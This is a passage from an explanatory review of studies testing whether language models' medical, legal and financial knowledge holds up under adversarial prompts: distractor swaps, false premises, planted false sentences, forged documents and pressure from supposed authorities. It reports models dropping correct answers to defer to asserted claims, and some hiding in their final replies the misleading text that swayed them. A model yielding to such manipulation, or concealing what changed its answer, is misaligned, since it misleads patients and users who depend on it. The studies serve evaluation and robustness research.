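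A score of 10% on four-option questions is well below the 25% expected from blind guessing, but this doesn't mean that the replacements taught the model something false. An attacker who gets eight tries at each correct answer, and leaves the wrong answers alone, can push even a pure guesser below 25%. If the guesser guessed again on each try, eight tries would be enough to turn almost every correct answer into a wrong one.

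Eight attempts also break fewer correct answers than they would if each worked independently. In the earlier version, Flan-T5-xl started from the same accuracy of 26.1% on disease questions, and one distant name broke 31.8% of its correct answers. Eight names that each independently had that chance would together have broken 95%. The best result was 61.7%, so some answers probably break easily while others withstand nearly every name on the list. Xian and colleagues likewise found that extra attempts eventually stop helping. They compared their rule with a more elaborate search that uses the model's earlier responses to choose the next name, and trying the nearest or most distant names in order was already competitive with it.

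### Two groups of names

The researchers measured how varied the names in successful replacements were, using a diversity index of 1 − Σ q², where q is each name's share of those replacements. The index is the probability that two successful replacements picked at random involve different names. If 100 successful replacements all use different names, the index is 0.99. If one name accounts for half of them and the other 50 all use different names, it is about 0.75.

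The index stayed high when n was strongly negative. Each question's correct answer has its own close neighbours, so the successful names varied across questions. They were also hard to tell apart from the correct answer. Some had nonstandard spellings, such as a missing possessive, and others lacked detail.

When n was strongly positive, the index dropped because a small set of obscure names kept recurring. The drugs included n-acetylglucosamine, an amino sugar with anti-inflammatory uses, and technetium Tc 99m exametazime, a radioactive agent for medical scans. The diseases included chromosome deletion syndromes and other rare conditions. These names recurred for every model, which Xian and colleagues took as a sign that they transfer from one model to another and work on many questions.

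Part of that pattern comes from the sampling rule. A name unlike most medical terms will be far from many correct answers, so the rule will select it repeatedly when n is large and positive. It would then appear often among the successes even if it caused no more wrong answers per use than any other name. To show that n-acetylglucosamine is unusually effective, a tester would have to divide its successes by the number of times it was selected.

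Near names usually caused more wrong answers than distant ones, but distant names caused more for MedAlpaca on the MedQA drug questions and for Flan-T5-xl on the MedMCQA disease questions. The researchers suggest that near names mislead models because they resemble the answer, and that distant names may do so because they are obscure in the context of the question.

### A man with chest pain

One example concerns a 73-year-old man who gets chest pain when he exerts himself and recovers after a few minutes of rest. He takes low-dose aspirin daily. His blood pressure is 127/85, his pulse is 75, and his heart and lungs sound normal. The task is to choose which medicines to add. Every option also includes nitroglycerin under the tongue as needed.

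| | Original | After the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| A | Amlodipine | Amlodipine |
| B (correct) | Metoprolol and a statin | Metoprolol and a statin |
| C | Metoprolol and ranolazine | N-acetylglucosamine and ranolazine |
| D | Amlodipine and a statin | Amlodipine and a statin |
| Answer from Flan-T5-large | B | D |

The new option C is a poor treatment for this man, and the model didn't choose it. But the model switched its answer from B to D, although neither of those options had changed. A doctor who knew why B was right would have no reason to reconsider it.

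The model may have partly relied on how often each drug appeared in the options. Metoprolol and amlodipine each appeared in two options at first, but after the replacement metoprolol appeared in only one. Exam writers often create wrong options by changing part of the correct one, so a drug that appears more than once is a useful hint. A model that used this hint could stop choosing the correct answer without losing any knowledge about chest pain. The example doesn't establish that this happened, but it shows how a correct choice can depend on one of the wrong options.

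The researchers also used Shapley values to explain each answer. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide credit for a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the tokens in the prompt, and the result is the model's prediction. Suppose a prompt has only two tokens, X and Y, and the probability of some answer is 0.2 with neither token, 0.5 with X alone, 0.3 with Y alone and 0.8 with both. X adds 0.3 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. Y's is 0.2, and together they account for the full rise from 0.2 to 0.8. A real prompt has too many combinations of tokens to try them all, so the researchers used an approximation. They could do this only for models with open weights.

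Replacing the name in option C changed the Shapley values markedly, especially near the new name. The token with the highest value closely tracked the model's prediction before and after the change. The explanation therefore supported D just as it had supported B, even though the patient, the question and the correct answer were the same. Xian and colleagues call such explanations deceptive.

That word is too strong for what the values measure. They describe which tokens moved the model towards its output, so when the output changes to D, an accurate explanation should change as well. The danger is that a doctor might read a highlighted passage as a medical reason for the answer, when it only shows which text the model's output was sensitive to. The researchers caution that the values need careful interpretation because the tokens in a sentence are not independent.

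### How many of the lost answers did the models know?

The chest-pain case shows brittle knowledge only if Flan-T5-large knew the treatment to begin with. Its accuracy on the MedQA drug questions was 28.7%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The guessing correction from the previous section, k = (4a − 1)/3, estimates that it knew about 5% of the answers. Dividing that by its accuracy, about 17% of its correct answers reflect knowledge. By this estimate, the other 83% were lucky guesses, and the chest-pain answer may well have been one of them.

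The same calculation gives very different results for different models.

| Questions and model | Accuracy before | Correct answers known | Lucky guesses | Largest loss in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA diseases, Flan-T5-xl | 26.1% | 6% | 94% | 31.8% |
| MedQA drugs, Flan-T5-xl | 31.8% | 29% | 71% | 13.5% |
| MedQA diseases, GPT-3.5 | 45.3% | 60% | 40% | 11.5% |
| MedMCQA diseases, Palmyra-Med-20B | 66.1% | 83% | 17% | 23.6% |

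In the first three rows, the model's lucky guesses outnumbered the answers it lost, so every lost answer could have been a lucky guess rather than something the model knew. Replacing a wrong option could plausibly undo a lucky guess, because a new name elsewhere in the list can change which of two nearly tied options the model picks, much as reordering the options did in the earlier experiments.

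The highest success rate, 61.7%, was measured at an accuracy where about 94% of the correct answers would be guesses, so it has less to do with knowledge than any other result in the study.

Lucky guesses don't explain Palmyra-Med's result as easily. By the guessing correction, 17% of its correct answers on the MedMCQA disease questions were lucky, but replacing a wrong option with a near name turned 23.6% of them wrong. Even if the replacements broke every lucky guess, the model must have known at least 6% or 7% of its correct answers and then got them wrong. But this too assumes that the model guesses among all four options. If it could always rule out two, lucky guesses would make up about 51% of its correct answers, which would again be more than enough to explain the loss.

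An attack's success rate is stronger evidence of brittleness when the model is more accurate. At an accuracy of 82.7%, about 93% of correct answers reflect knowledge under the same four-option assumption, and about 7% are guesses. An attack that made a quarter of the correct answers wrong would therefore have to change many that the model knew. The same success rate would be much weaker evidence in a model with an accuracy of 31.8%.

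Guessing doesn't account for every difference between the models, though. PaLM 2 and Flan-T5-large both scored 28.7% on the MedQA drug questions, but swapping in near names turned 11.5% of PaLM 2's correct answers wrong, compared with 14.6% of Flan-T5-large's. Palmyra-Med was more accurate than MedAlpaca and nearly three times its size, but lost more of its correct answers in most comparisons. Xian and colleagues reasonably concluded that size alone doesn't make a model robust.

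A low loss can also mislead. A model that always picks A would give the same answer whichever wrong option was replaced, so its loss would be zero even if it had no medical knowledge.

### When the new wrong option is also right

Guessing affects both groups of names, but a near name may also be a correct answer. The researchers excluded the correct answer from the list of candidates, but that doesn't exclude synonyms or other spellings. If the correct answer is "Crohn's disease" and the list contains "Crohn disease", a strongly negative n makes "Crohn disease" likely to be chosen as the replacement. A model that picks it would be marked wrong even though its answer is correct.

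Xian and colleagues give the example of "diabetes" beside "diabetes II". A model that switches to the broader name may have learned that the patient's symptoms indicate diabetes without learning which type. It may have chosen "diabetes II" earlier because no other option mentioned diabetes. However, a patient with type 2 diabetes does have diabetes, so the broader answer is true but less specific. Whether it is an error depends on how much detail the question requires. The invented glaucoma list has the same difficulty. Someone with open-angle glaucoma has glaucoma and must not take beltrazine, so a model that chose that option would not endanger the patient.

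A replacement can create a second correct answer even when the names look nothing alike. One printed example describes a 41-year-old woman with signs of an overactive thyroid and a lump in her neck. Her nephew has proposed a genetic cause, and the question asks which finding should most suggest a different cause. Flan-T5-large first gave the expected answer, nonpitting edema (a kind of swelling). The researchers then replaced "fine tremor" with "nonpuerperal galactorrhea" (milk production unrelated to childbirth), and the model chose the new option. A doctor could defend this answer, because the symptom can point to a tumour of the pituitary gland, and some pituitary tumours cause an overactive thyroid.

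Three other printed examples don't fit the researchers' definition. In a question about a man with signs of an opioid overdose, the correct treatment is naloxone. The model chose phentolamine before the replacement and methadone after it, so it was wrong both times. It was also wrong both times about a drug for Dravet syndrome, a severe form of epilepsy. In an example involving the sleeping drug zolpidem, the replacement removed the correct answer. We can't tell from these cases how many such errors are included in the success rates, but they are a reason to have a doctor check the changed questions before anyone takes a drop in score as evidence that the model lacks knowledge.

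### Near and far, missing and brittle

The two groups of names do not match the two kinds of failure. A model that confuses the correct answer with a close neighbour is not necessarily missing a detail, and a model that fails because of an absurd distant name does not necessarily have the fact and lose it.

If the model chooses wrongly when the new option has a name similar to the correct answer's, it may lack the detail that separates the two. Its knowledge may instead be brittle, so that it gives the detail reliably when asked an open question but loses it when the similar names appear together. The replacement may also be an acceptable answer, in which case the model didn't fail.

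If a model answers correctly but then fails when a distant name replaces a wrong option, its original answer may have been a guess, in which case the knowledge was missing from the start. The model may instead have worked by elimination, knowing why three familiar options were wrong but not why the fourth was right. Elimination fails with an unfamiliar name because the model has learned nothing that would rule it out. The failure counts as brittle recall only if the model knew the correct answer directly, and one correct answer on one set of four options can't establish that.

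A tester could start by removing the options from the question about the man with chest pain and asking several times, in different words, what to add to the aspirin. If Flan-T5-large regularly named metoprolol and a statin, its switch to D would be a case of brittle knowledge. If it never did, its first answer was probably luck, or a choice it could make only when given the options.

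## How well does correct knowledge hold up in medicine, law and finance?

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a short study in JAMA Network Open, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of the questions. Six models answered both versions of those 68 questions, with instructions to reason step by step.

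| Model | Original | Correct option replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The paper's text assigns three of these drops to the wrong models, but the figures in its table are consistent. With only 68 questions, each one changes the score by about 1.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points. The endpoints of all the published intervals match whole numbers of questions out of 74, not 68, so the intervals may come from a slightly different set of questions.

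### Rejecting every option

Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions need the same clinical reasoning. A model that reasons should therefore score the same on both, and a drop suggests that it relies on familiar patterns.

But the altered question sets a different task, because the model has to decide whether any option is good enough rather than which is best. For beltrazine this would hardly matter, because a model that has learned that glaucoma is the only contraindication can reject asthma, gout and epilepsy. Many exam questions ask for the best next step with a patient, though, and the second-best step may be defensible. In the example that Bedi and colleagues print, the correct answer was "Reassurance". A model could have learned that and still pick the closest remaining option once it was removed. The clinician approved only 68 of the 100 altered questions, which suggests that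 "none" is often a poor substitute for the original answer.

Lucky guesses can't explain the larger drops. Llama's score fell by 38 points, but if the questions have four options, the guessing correction implies that it got only about 6% of all questions right by luck.

Two more tests, which Bedi and colleagues did not run, would help to show whether the models still had the facts. One is to replace a wrong option with "None of the other answers", to see whether models avoid or favour that phrase whatever the question. The other is to remove the options altogether, as with the chest-pain question in the previous section. The study's results show that the models often needed to see the right answer to choose it, but not whether they could have named it themselves.

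DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models that think at length before answering, lost the least accuracy. They may settle on an answer before comparing it with the options, which would make it easier to notice if it isn't among them.

### A flip rate of 59.1%

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, shuffled the options in 4,183 MedMCQA questions and gave them to MedGemma, Google's medical model. On average, the model changed its answer 59.1% of the time, including changes from one wrong answer to another. In one case it correctly chose B, then chose B again after a different option had moved there.

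Much of this apparent brittleness is probably missing knowledge. The four-billion-parameter MedGemma scored 47.6% with the options in their original order. After correcting for guessing, that score corresponds to knowing about 30% of the answers and guessing the other 70%. Two independent guesses among four options differ three quarters of the time, so guessing alone would produce a flip rate of about 52%.

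The paper's results are also inconsistent on how much the order of the options matters. Rotating the options lowered accuracy by up to 27.4 points, which would put it below chance. In another experiment, on 1,000 questions, accuracy averaged 45.1% across four orders, and taking the majority answer across those orders raised it to 49.0%.

Other results in the study are better evidence of brittle knowledge. When Sadanandan and Behzadan scored the model by its most probable option letter instead of its written answer, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 51.8%, so some errors arose in writing or extracting the answer. Asking the model to reason step by step made 750 correct answers wrong and corrected only 512 wrong ones. In a question about organophosphate poisoning, the model's reasoning reached the right antidote, atropine, but then continued, and its final answer was neostigmine, which would make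 the poisoning worse.

### Taking the options away

People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms don't usually list possible diagnoses for it to choose from. *Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such a list helps GPT-4.1-mini, using 949 diagnosis questions from MedQA, each asked five times. The model scored 82.1% with the answer options and 59.9% without them.

Recognising an answer is easier than producing it because the model has less to rule out. When the model is given options, a weak association can be enough, as it was for glaucoma when no other eye disease was listed. Without options, the model has to pick the right disease from all those it could name, including closely related ones that the exam writer left out. Options also allow guessing. If the model guessed at random among four options on the 40.1% of questions it got wrong without them, it would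 gain about 10 points. The other 12 points would have to come from recognition, elimination or differences in grading.

Another language model judged the open answers. When doctors checked a sample of similar judgements, they found that the judge tended to reject diagnoses that were close to the reference answer. Some of the missing 22.2 points may therefore have been lost on acceptable answers that were worded differently.

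Answer options can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Adding them changed whether the answer was correct on 28.3% of the MedQA questions. Since the net gain was 22.2 points, about 25% of the questions must have gone from wrong to right and 3% from right to wrong. On 921 questions from the harder MedXpertQA exam, accuracy rose only from 19.3% to 23.2%. The same calculation gives 14% going from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong, so with options the model missed more than half of the questions it had answered correctly without them. Some of these changes are random, because Li and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7.

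### Typos, paraphrases and everyday words

Small changes to a question's wording do much less damage in some tests. *BioPulse-QA* (Bhattarai, Keloth and colleagues, 2026) gave four models recent drug labels, trial records and clinical guidelines to answer questions about, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with a reference answer. Typos in the questions about drug labels changed no model's score. On the other documents, typos changed the scores of GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash by at most 0.01, while the small Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.05 on guidelines and 0.06 on trial records.

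Paraphrases had larger effects, in both directions. On drug labels, o1's score fell from 0.91 to 0.825, while Gemini's score on guidelines rose from 0.65 to 0.80. Some of this may come from the scoring, which penalises correct answers in unexpected words. The test also gave the models the source document, so it measures reading rather than recall.

In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, Zhao and Yang (2026) replaced medical terms with everyday ones in 300 items, 100 from each of three datasets. Across the four small models they tested, average accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. The rewording still caused errors on individual questions, such as a MedQA case about a patient with lupus and a blood clot, where two of the four models no longer gave the correct answer once the laboratory tests had everyday names.

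Real patients' questions differ from exam questions in more than vocabulary. Li and colleagues collected 2,697 requests for a diagnosis from an online medical service and had a model rewrite each one as a neutral clinical description. Five models suggested fewer diagnoses for the rewritten versions, and a larger share of them were plausible, but the shorter lists left out more of the likely and dangerous conditions. Li and colleagues compared the answers with reference lists chosen by a vote among three other language models, so the reference lists only approximate what a doctor would accept.

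### One false sentence

Models lose more accuracy when the prompt contains a false statement. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) took 10,932 medical questions and added one false sentence to each in support of a wrong option. The sentence might give an invented exception to a rule or the wrong threshold for a treatment. Average accuracy across 11 combinations of model and thinking setting fell from 71.1% to 38.0%.

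The models abandoned 51.5% of the answers they had originally got right. In 45.4% of cases they moved to the option that the sentence supported, so random instability explains little of the damage. Lucky guesses also explain little of it. The questions average about five and a half options, and with that many, only about a tenth of the original correct answers count as lucky under the guessing correction.

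| Model and thinking setting | Original accuracy | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, none | 74.9% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 81.3% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 83.1% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 83.5% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, minimal | 71.0% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, medium | 77.6% | 54.0% |

More thinking made GPT-5.4 harder to mislead but made the two Gemini models easier to mislead. All three models were released in February and March 2026, so the figures don't cover models released in the second half of the year.

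Clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 of the altered questions and confirmed that the original answer was still correct for 84.3%. Some apparent errors on the rest may be reasonable responses to a changed question. In a separate review of 89 responses, they judged that 38.2% were wrong, relied on the false claim and could cause serious harm. This percentage doesn't estimate how often a misled model is dangerous, because the review included a higher share of wrong responses (75 of 89) than the benchmark as a whole.

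Zhao and Yang found a much smaller effect with a weaker test. They put a false health claim before each question, together with a note that evidence did not support it. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points, with drops ranging from 2.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 12.4 for Mistral-7B. But in one of their three datasets the task is to judge whether a tweet favours vaccines, and in another the model is given a passage to read. On the 100 MedQA questions, the closest to a test of stored knowledge, false claims lowered accuracy by an average of 3.5 points and everyday wording lowered it by 2.25. The claims often had little to do with the questions, because software matched them by shared words.

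### Lost knowledge or deference?

A model that gives up a correct answer after reading a false sentence may still have the fact stored, because reading the sentence doesn't change its weights. It may switch to the answer the prompt favours out of deference to whoever appears to be behind the prompt. It may also treat the false sentence as evidence and rely on it too heavily.

A second version of Zhou and colleagues' test suggests that the knowledge was still usable. Every option came with a supporting sentence, which was true for the correct option and false for the others, so the prompt no longer favoured a single answer. Average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no added text. The true sentence may have helped, and the models still lost 18.7% of their original correct answers. But if a false sentence erased a model's knowledge, several should have done more damage than one. Warning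 three of the models that added text might be false also saved between 10 and 14 of every 100 correct answers. The warning contained no medical information, so the models must already have had the knowledge to answer those questions.

The stated source of a false claim strongly affected how often it overturned a correct answer. False claims that Zhou and colleagues attributed to a patient overturned 18.5% of correct answers. Claims with no stated source overturned 65.2%, and claims attributed to an authority, such as a guideline or a discharge note, overturned 69.5%. The low rate for patients' claims suggests that the models were not simply agreeing with whoever was talking to them.

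Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues point out in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* that in medicine it may generally be desirable for a model to stick to the context it receives. Guidelines change after a model's training ends, and a hospital that supplies a new one will want the model to use it. The same tendency, useful when a guideline is real, can also lead a model to follow a forged one.

Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, tested social pressure and misleading content separately. They asked five models 1,273 MedQA questions and challenged each model after it answered. In some follow-ups, they only asked the model to check its work. In others, they told it that a senior clinician believed a wrong option was correct, or gave it several sentences of medical text supporting one. They instructed the model that wrote this text to keep it medically accurate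 and not to contradict the correct answer.

| Follow-up | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 91.2% | 92.5% | 84.7% |
| Double-check your reasoning | 81.5% | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| A senior clinician prefers a wrong option | 54.0% | 92.0% | 75.3% |
| Text presented as a search result | 13.5% | 47.8% | 27.6% |

The clinician's opinion barely affected GPT-4.1, but the model lost almost half of its accuracy after the medical text, so its problem was how it weighed information. Both lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, which also fell by nearly ten points when the follow-up only asked the model to double-check. Claude's accuracy fell by only about two points when similar suggestions appeared in the first prompt, before it had answered. The five models lost between 11% and 14% of their accuracy when the wrong options were more plausible.

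Other models seem to defer to what the prompt asserts more than they weigh evidence. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) covers three models that think before answering, using part of the MedMisBench questions. All three adopted a wrong answer 10 to 27 points more often when the prompt asserted it without argument than when the prompt gave fabricated evidence for it. The models mentioned the misleading text in 81% to 98% of their thinking, but in as few as 7% of their final responses, so a user may never learn what changed the answer.

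Changing only an argument's supposed author gives a cleaner measure of deference. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) used 2,052 questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. After a model had answered correctly, they showed it an argument of one to ten sentences for a wrong option. Models gave up between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) of their correct answers, and GPT-5.1 gave up 23.4%. The researchers then repeated the test, telling each model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session. This raised the average share of answers given up by 7.1 points, and Qwen3.5-4B's share by 18.7, although it added no support for the wrong answer.

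A model can reject false evidence and still give the answer that the evidence supports. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) describes this in models that read medical images. During a conversation about a real scan, the user objects and sends an image of a forged document. In their visible replies, the models commonly rejected the document but changed their answer anyway. It would be a mistake to count these cases as missing knowledge, because the replies show that the models recognized the forgery.

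In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) put nine models under escalating pressure in clinical conversations and found that models that gave a good first diagnosis did not always keep it. A tester can check whether a model still has the fact by asking again in a new conversation. The small Llama model described earlier recovered most of its abandoned answers this way.

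### Law: the same question, twenty times

Evidence outside medicine is thin, and most of it concerns judgement or reading rather than the recall of settled facts. The most direct legal test is *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025), which summarised 500 decisions of US federal appeals courts and asked models which of the two parties should win. Each model was given each question 20 times, in identical words and at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

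The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, using only cases in which one judge had dissented. The models agreed with the court about half the time, from 46.4% for Gemini to 53.9% for GPT-4o. When a legal expert compared answers from the same model that reached opposite conclusions, the expert found none of the analysis unsound. The model had weighed the same arguments differently. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a consistent ruling, but it doesn't show that a model knew a legal rule and then lost that knowledge.

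Rewording has a similar limitation when the question is about interpretation. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether 15 models could judge the ordinary meaning of words in insurance contracts, as some US judges have asked chatbots to do. One scenario asks whether a policy for "landscaping" covers a contractor who installed a trampoline in a garden. The team worded the question for each of 138 scenarios in nine ways, for example by swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes", or by asking whether the policyholder was not covered. The models' judgements were inconsistent across these versions and at best moderately correlated with those of ordinary people. Since people also disagree about such cases, the inconsistency shows that the models' judgement is unreliable, but it may have nothing to do with stored facts.

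Contract questions come closer to having a fixed answer, though the prompt includes the contract. In one experiment in *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Qwen-3.5-9B answered 30 questions about contracts under four request formats, three times each. It usually gave the same answer when the format stayed the same, but its accuracy ranged from 66.7% to 83.3% depending on the format. It answered only 16 questions correctly all twelve times, and gave the same wrong answer all twelve times on four others.

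Nikeghbal and colleagues used counterarguments to test models' knowledge without documents, and the models did badly on law. Averaged over the seven models, they gave up 74.7% of their correct answers in professional law and 63.3% in jurisprudence, compared with 59.2% in econometrics and 20.9% in elementary mathematics. Law isn't unusual, since the rates for two health subjects, human aging and virology, were 72.1% and 69.2%. Each subject has only about 36 questions, and the averages include the small Llama model, which gave up nearly all its correct answers. Models also found it easier to write arguments for wrong answers in the subjects where they later gave up more correct ones. Legal questions may leave more room for plausible arguments for a wrong answer.

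### Finance: false premises

*AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) has 100 questions on finance, 100 on law and 200 on health. Each prompt presents a falsehood as fact and then asks a related question. One begins "As we know, cash is the least liquid asset" and asks why advisers recommend an emergency fund in cash. A response counts as correct if a reader would realise from it that the premise is false.

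| Model | Health, basic / advanced | Finance, basic / advanced | Law, basic / advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% / 87% | 96% / 82% | 94% / 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% / 68% | 92% / 64% | 58% / 68% |
| Qwen3-30B | 82% / 55% | 94% / 78% | 78% / 82% |
| Average of all six models | 80% / 65% | 92% / 72% | 70% / 76% |

Basic finance questions had the highest average score, but scores fell more from basic to advanced questions in finance than in health or law. GPT-5 had an advantage because the researchers used it to help write the questions. Empty and garbled responses also counted as failures. When the researchers removed every question that had drawn such a response from any model, Qwen3-Next-80B's average rose from 73.3% to 94.7%.

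The score measures whether a model corrects the user, and a model can know that a premise is false without mentioning it. One finance prompt wrongly calls the cash-to-revenue ratio a common measure of solvency, then asks what a high debt-to-equity ratio indicates. A model can answer that question well without mentioning the first ratio, and all six models failed the item. Szelestey and colleagues also counted the correct facts in longer answers from Qwen3-30B. Its finance answers averaged 7.23 correct facts with a false premise in the prompt and 7.25 without one.

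## How often does a model hold the fact it fails to give?

Most of the tests in medicine, law and finance started from a correct answer and counted how often changing the prompt led to a wrong one. To find out how many wrong answers involve a fact the model has stored, a tester instead has to show first that the model has the fact, and then ask about it in other ways. Calderon and colleagues did this with WikiProfile, a collection of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. They tested 13 Google and OpenAI models from 2025, with and without thinking. Each model answered every question eight times, which gave about 4.5 million responses.

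### Ten questions about one bassist

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

| Purpose | Form | What the model sees |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Unfinished passage | The Wikipedia text about the band, cut off just before Paterson's name |
| Encoding | Passage and question | The same text, ending with a question about the bassist |
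| Knowledge | Direct question, in two wordings | Who was the bassist who formed Love and Money? |
| Knowledge | Reversed question, in two wordings | Which band did Bobby Paterson form? |
| Recognition | Multiple choice | The four knowledge questions, each with four options |

The passage is typically about 100 words long. Developers probably train their models on Wikipedia, so the passage recreates the context in which the fact appeared in training. If the model can't produce Paterson's name even with that context, the fact probably isn't in its weights.

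Each question q gets a grade from its eight responses:

g(q) = correct responses / (correct responses + incorrect responses)

A fact counts as encoded if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding tests. It counts as known if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four knowledge questions. A fact that is encoded but not known is brittle, and one that is neither encoded nor known is missing, as far as these tests can detect.

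The grade excludes refusals and answers too vague to judge. These were rare, but one correct response and seven refusals would earn a perfect 1. The threshold is also lenient. Five correct responses out of eight are enough to pass, so the model can still get a "known" fact wrong more than a third of the time. When Calderon and colleagues raised the threshold to as high as 0.99, the percentages changed but their main findings held.

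The models took the encoding tests only without thinking, because a model that thinks might work out the answer from other facts.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and graded the responses. It also used web search to identify questions with more than one right answer, which the researchers discarded. Faulty questions could still be mistaken for brittle knowledge, so the researchers checked by hand 237 facts that had a question all four strong models failed, and removed 43 of them. In another sample of 50 facts that three of the four models had failed on, they found only three errors.

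### Stored but not produced

The tests sort the facts into five profiles. The table shows the share of facts with each profile for four of the models.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 56.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% |
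| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 17.6% | 31.6% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 6.8% | 23.1% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

In the last profile, the model may have deduced or guessed the answer from related facts, or the encoding tests may have missed a fact the model had stored.

Gemini 3 and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro encoded but failed to recall 26% of all the facts, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With thinking, those figures fell to 11% and 12%. GPT-5.2 did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5. It encoded 92% of the facts and failed to recall 18% even with thinking.

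Of the facts GPT-5.2 couldn't give even with thinking, 72% were recall failures, meaning the model had encoded the fact but couldn't recall it. For Gemini 3 Pro the figure was 87%. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, had failed to encode 85% of the facts, so nearly all its failures came from missing knowledge.

Recall in the Gemma models improved a great deal with size when measured as a share of the facts each model had encoded, although Calderon and colleagues conclude from the same models that a larger model stores more facts without necessarily getting better at recalling them. Without thinking, Gemma 3 1B recalled only 6% of the facts it had encoded, while the 27-billion-parameter version recalled 47%. Recall failures did rise from 13% of all facts in the smallest model to about 32% in the largest, but the larger models also had far more encoded facts that they could fail to recall.

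The passage may also make encoding look more common than it is. A hundred words about a band narrow down who its bassist could be, and a strong model might guess the name without having stored it. The researchers chose answers that were hard to guess, and Gemma 3 1B's low score shows that a weak model can rarely guess the answer from the passage. But a model that knows more about Scottish bands would guess better.

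### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points.

They infer that recall is now the main difficulty with rare facts, which is correct by number of failures. Out of 100 rare facts, Gemini 3 Pro had failed to encode about 5 or 6, and had encoded but couldn't directly recall about 35. But rarity still affects what a model stores. Encoding failures were 11 times as common among rare facts as among popular ones, while recall failures were a little over twice as common. The 5-point gap in encoding between popular and rare facts looks small partly because both scores are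 close to 100%.

The sample contains only Wikipedia pages, so the results don't show how often a model would have encoded a detail that appears only in the leaflet for a rarely prescribed drug. Such a detail is probably rarer in training text than facts from even the least visited pages in the sample.

### Reversed questions

A model that has learned a statement in one order may fail when a question requires the other order, which researchers call the reversal curse. For example, it may be able to name the bassist of Love and Money but not the band that Bobby Paterson formed. Without thinking, GPT-5 correctly answered both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reversed questions for 74%. The difference between the two wordings in each pair was not statistically significant, so the gap comes from the direction of the question.

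Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer. The disadvantage disappeared with multiple choice, where nine models did better on the reversed questions. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have learned the link in both directions and fail only at recalling it in one of them.

Another explanation is that a model can pick the right option without having learned to get from Paterson to the band. Once "Love and Money" appears among the options, it can check whether Paterson belongs to that band, which uses the link in its original direction.

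The direction of a question also matters for interpreting the overall results, because the test for knowing a fact is much stricter than the test for encoding it. GPT-5 passed all four knowledge questions for about 65% of the facts it had encoded, so it failed to recall about 35%. If only the two direct questions had counted, which follow the direction of the Wikipedia article, it would have failed to recall 17%. Someone who asked only direct questions would therefore not encounter about half of these failures.

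### Recovery through thinking

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. GPT-5 was near the top of that range. Such facts accounted for 33.7 percentage points, and thinking recovered 21.5 of those points. Thinking recovered less than 20% of the facts that these models hadn't encoded, which suggests that it mostly helps a model reach facts it has already stored.

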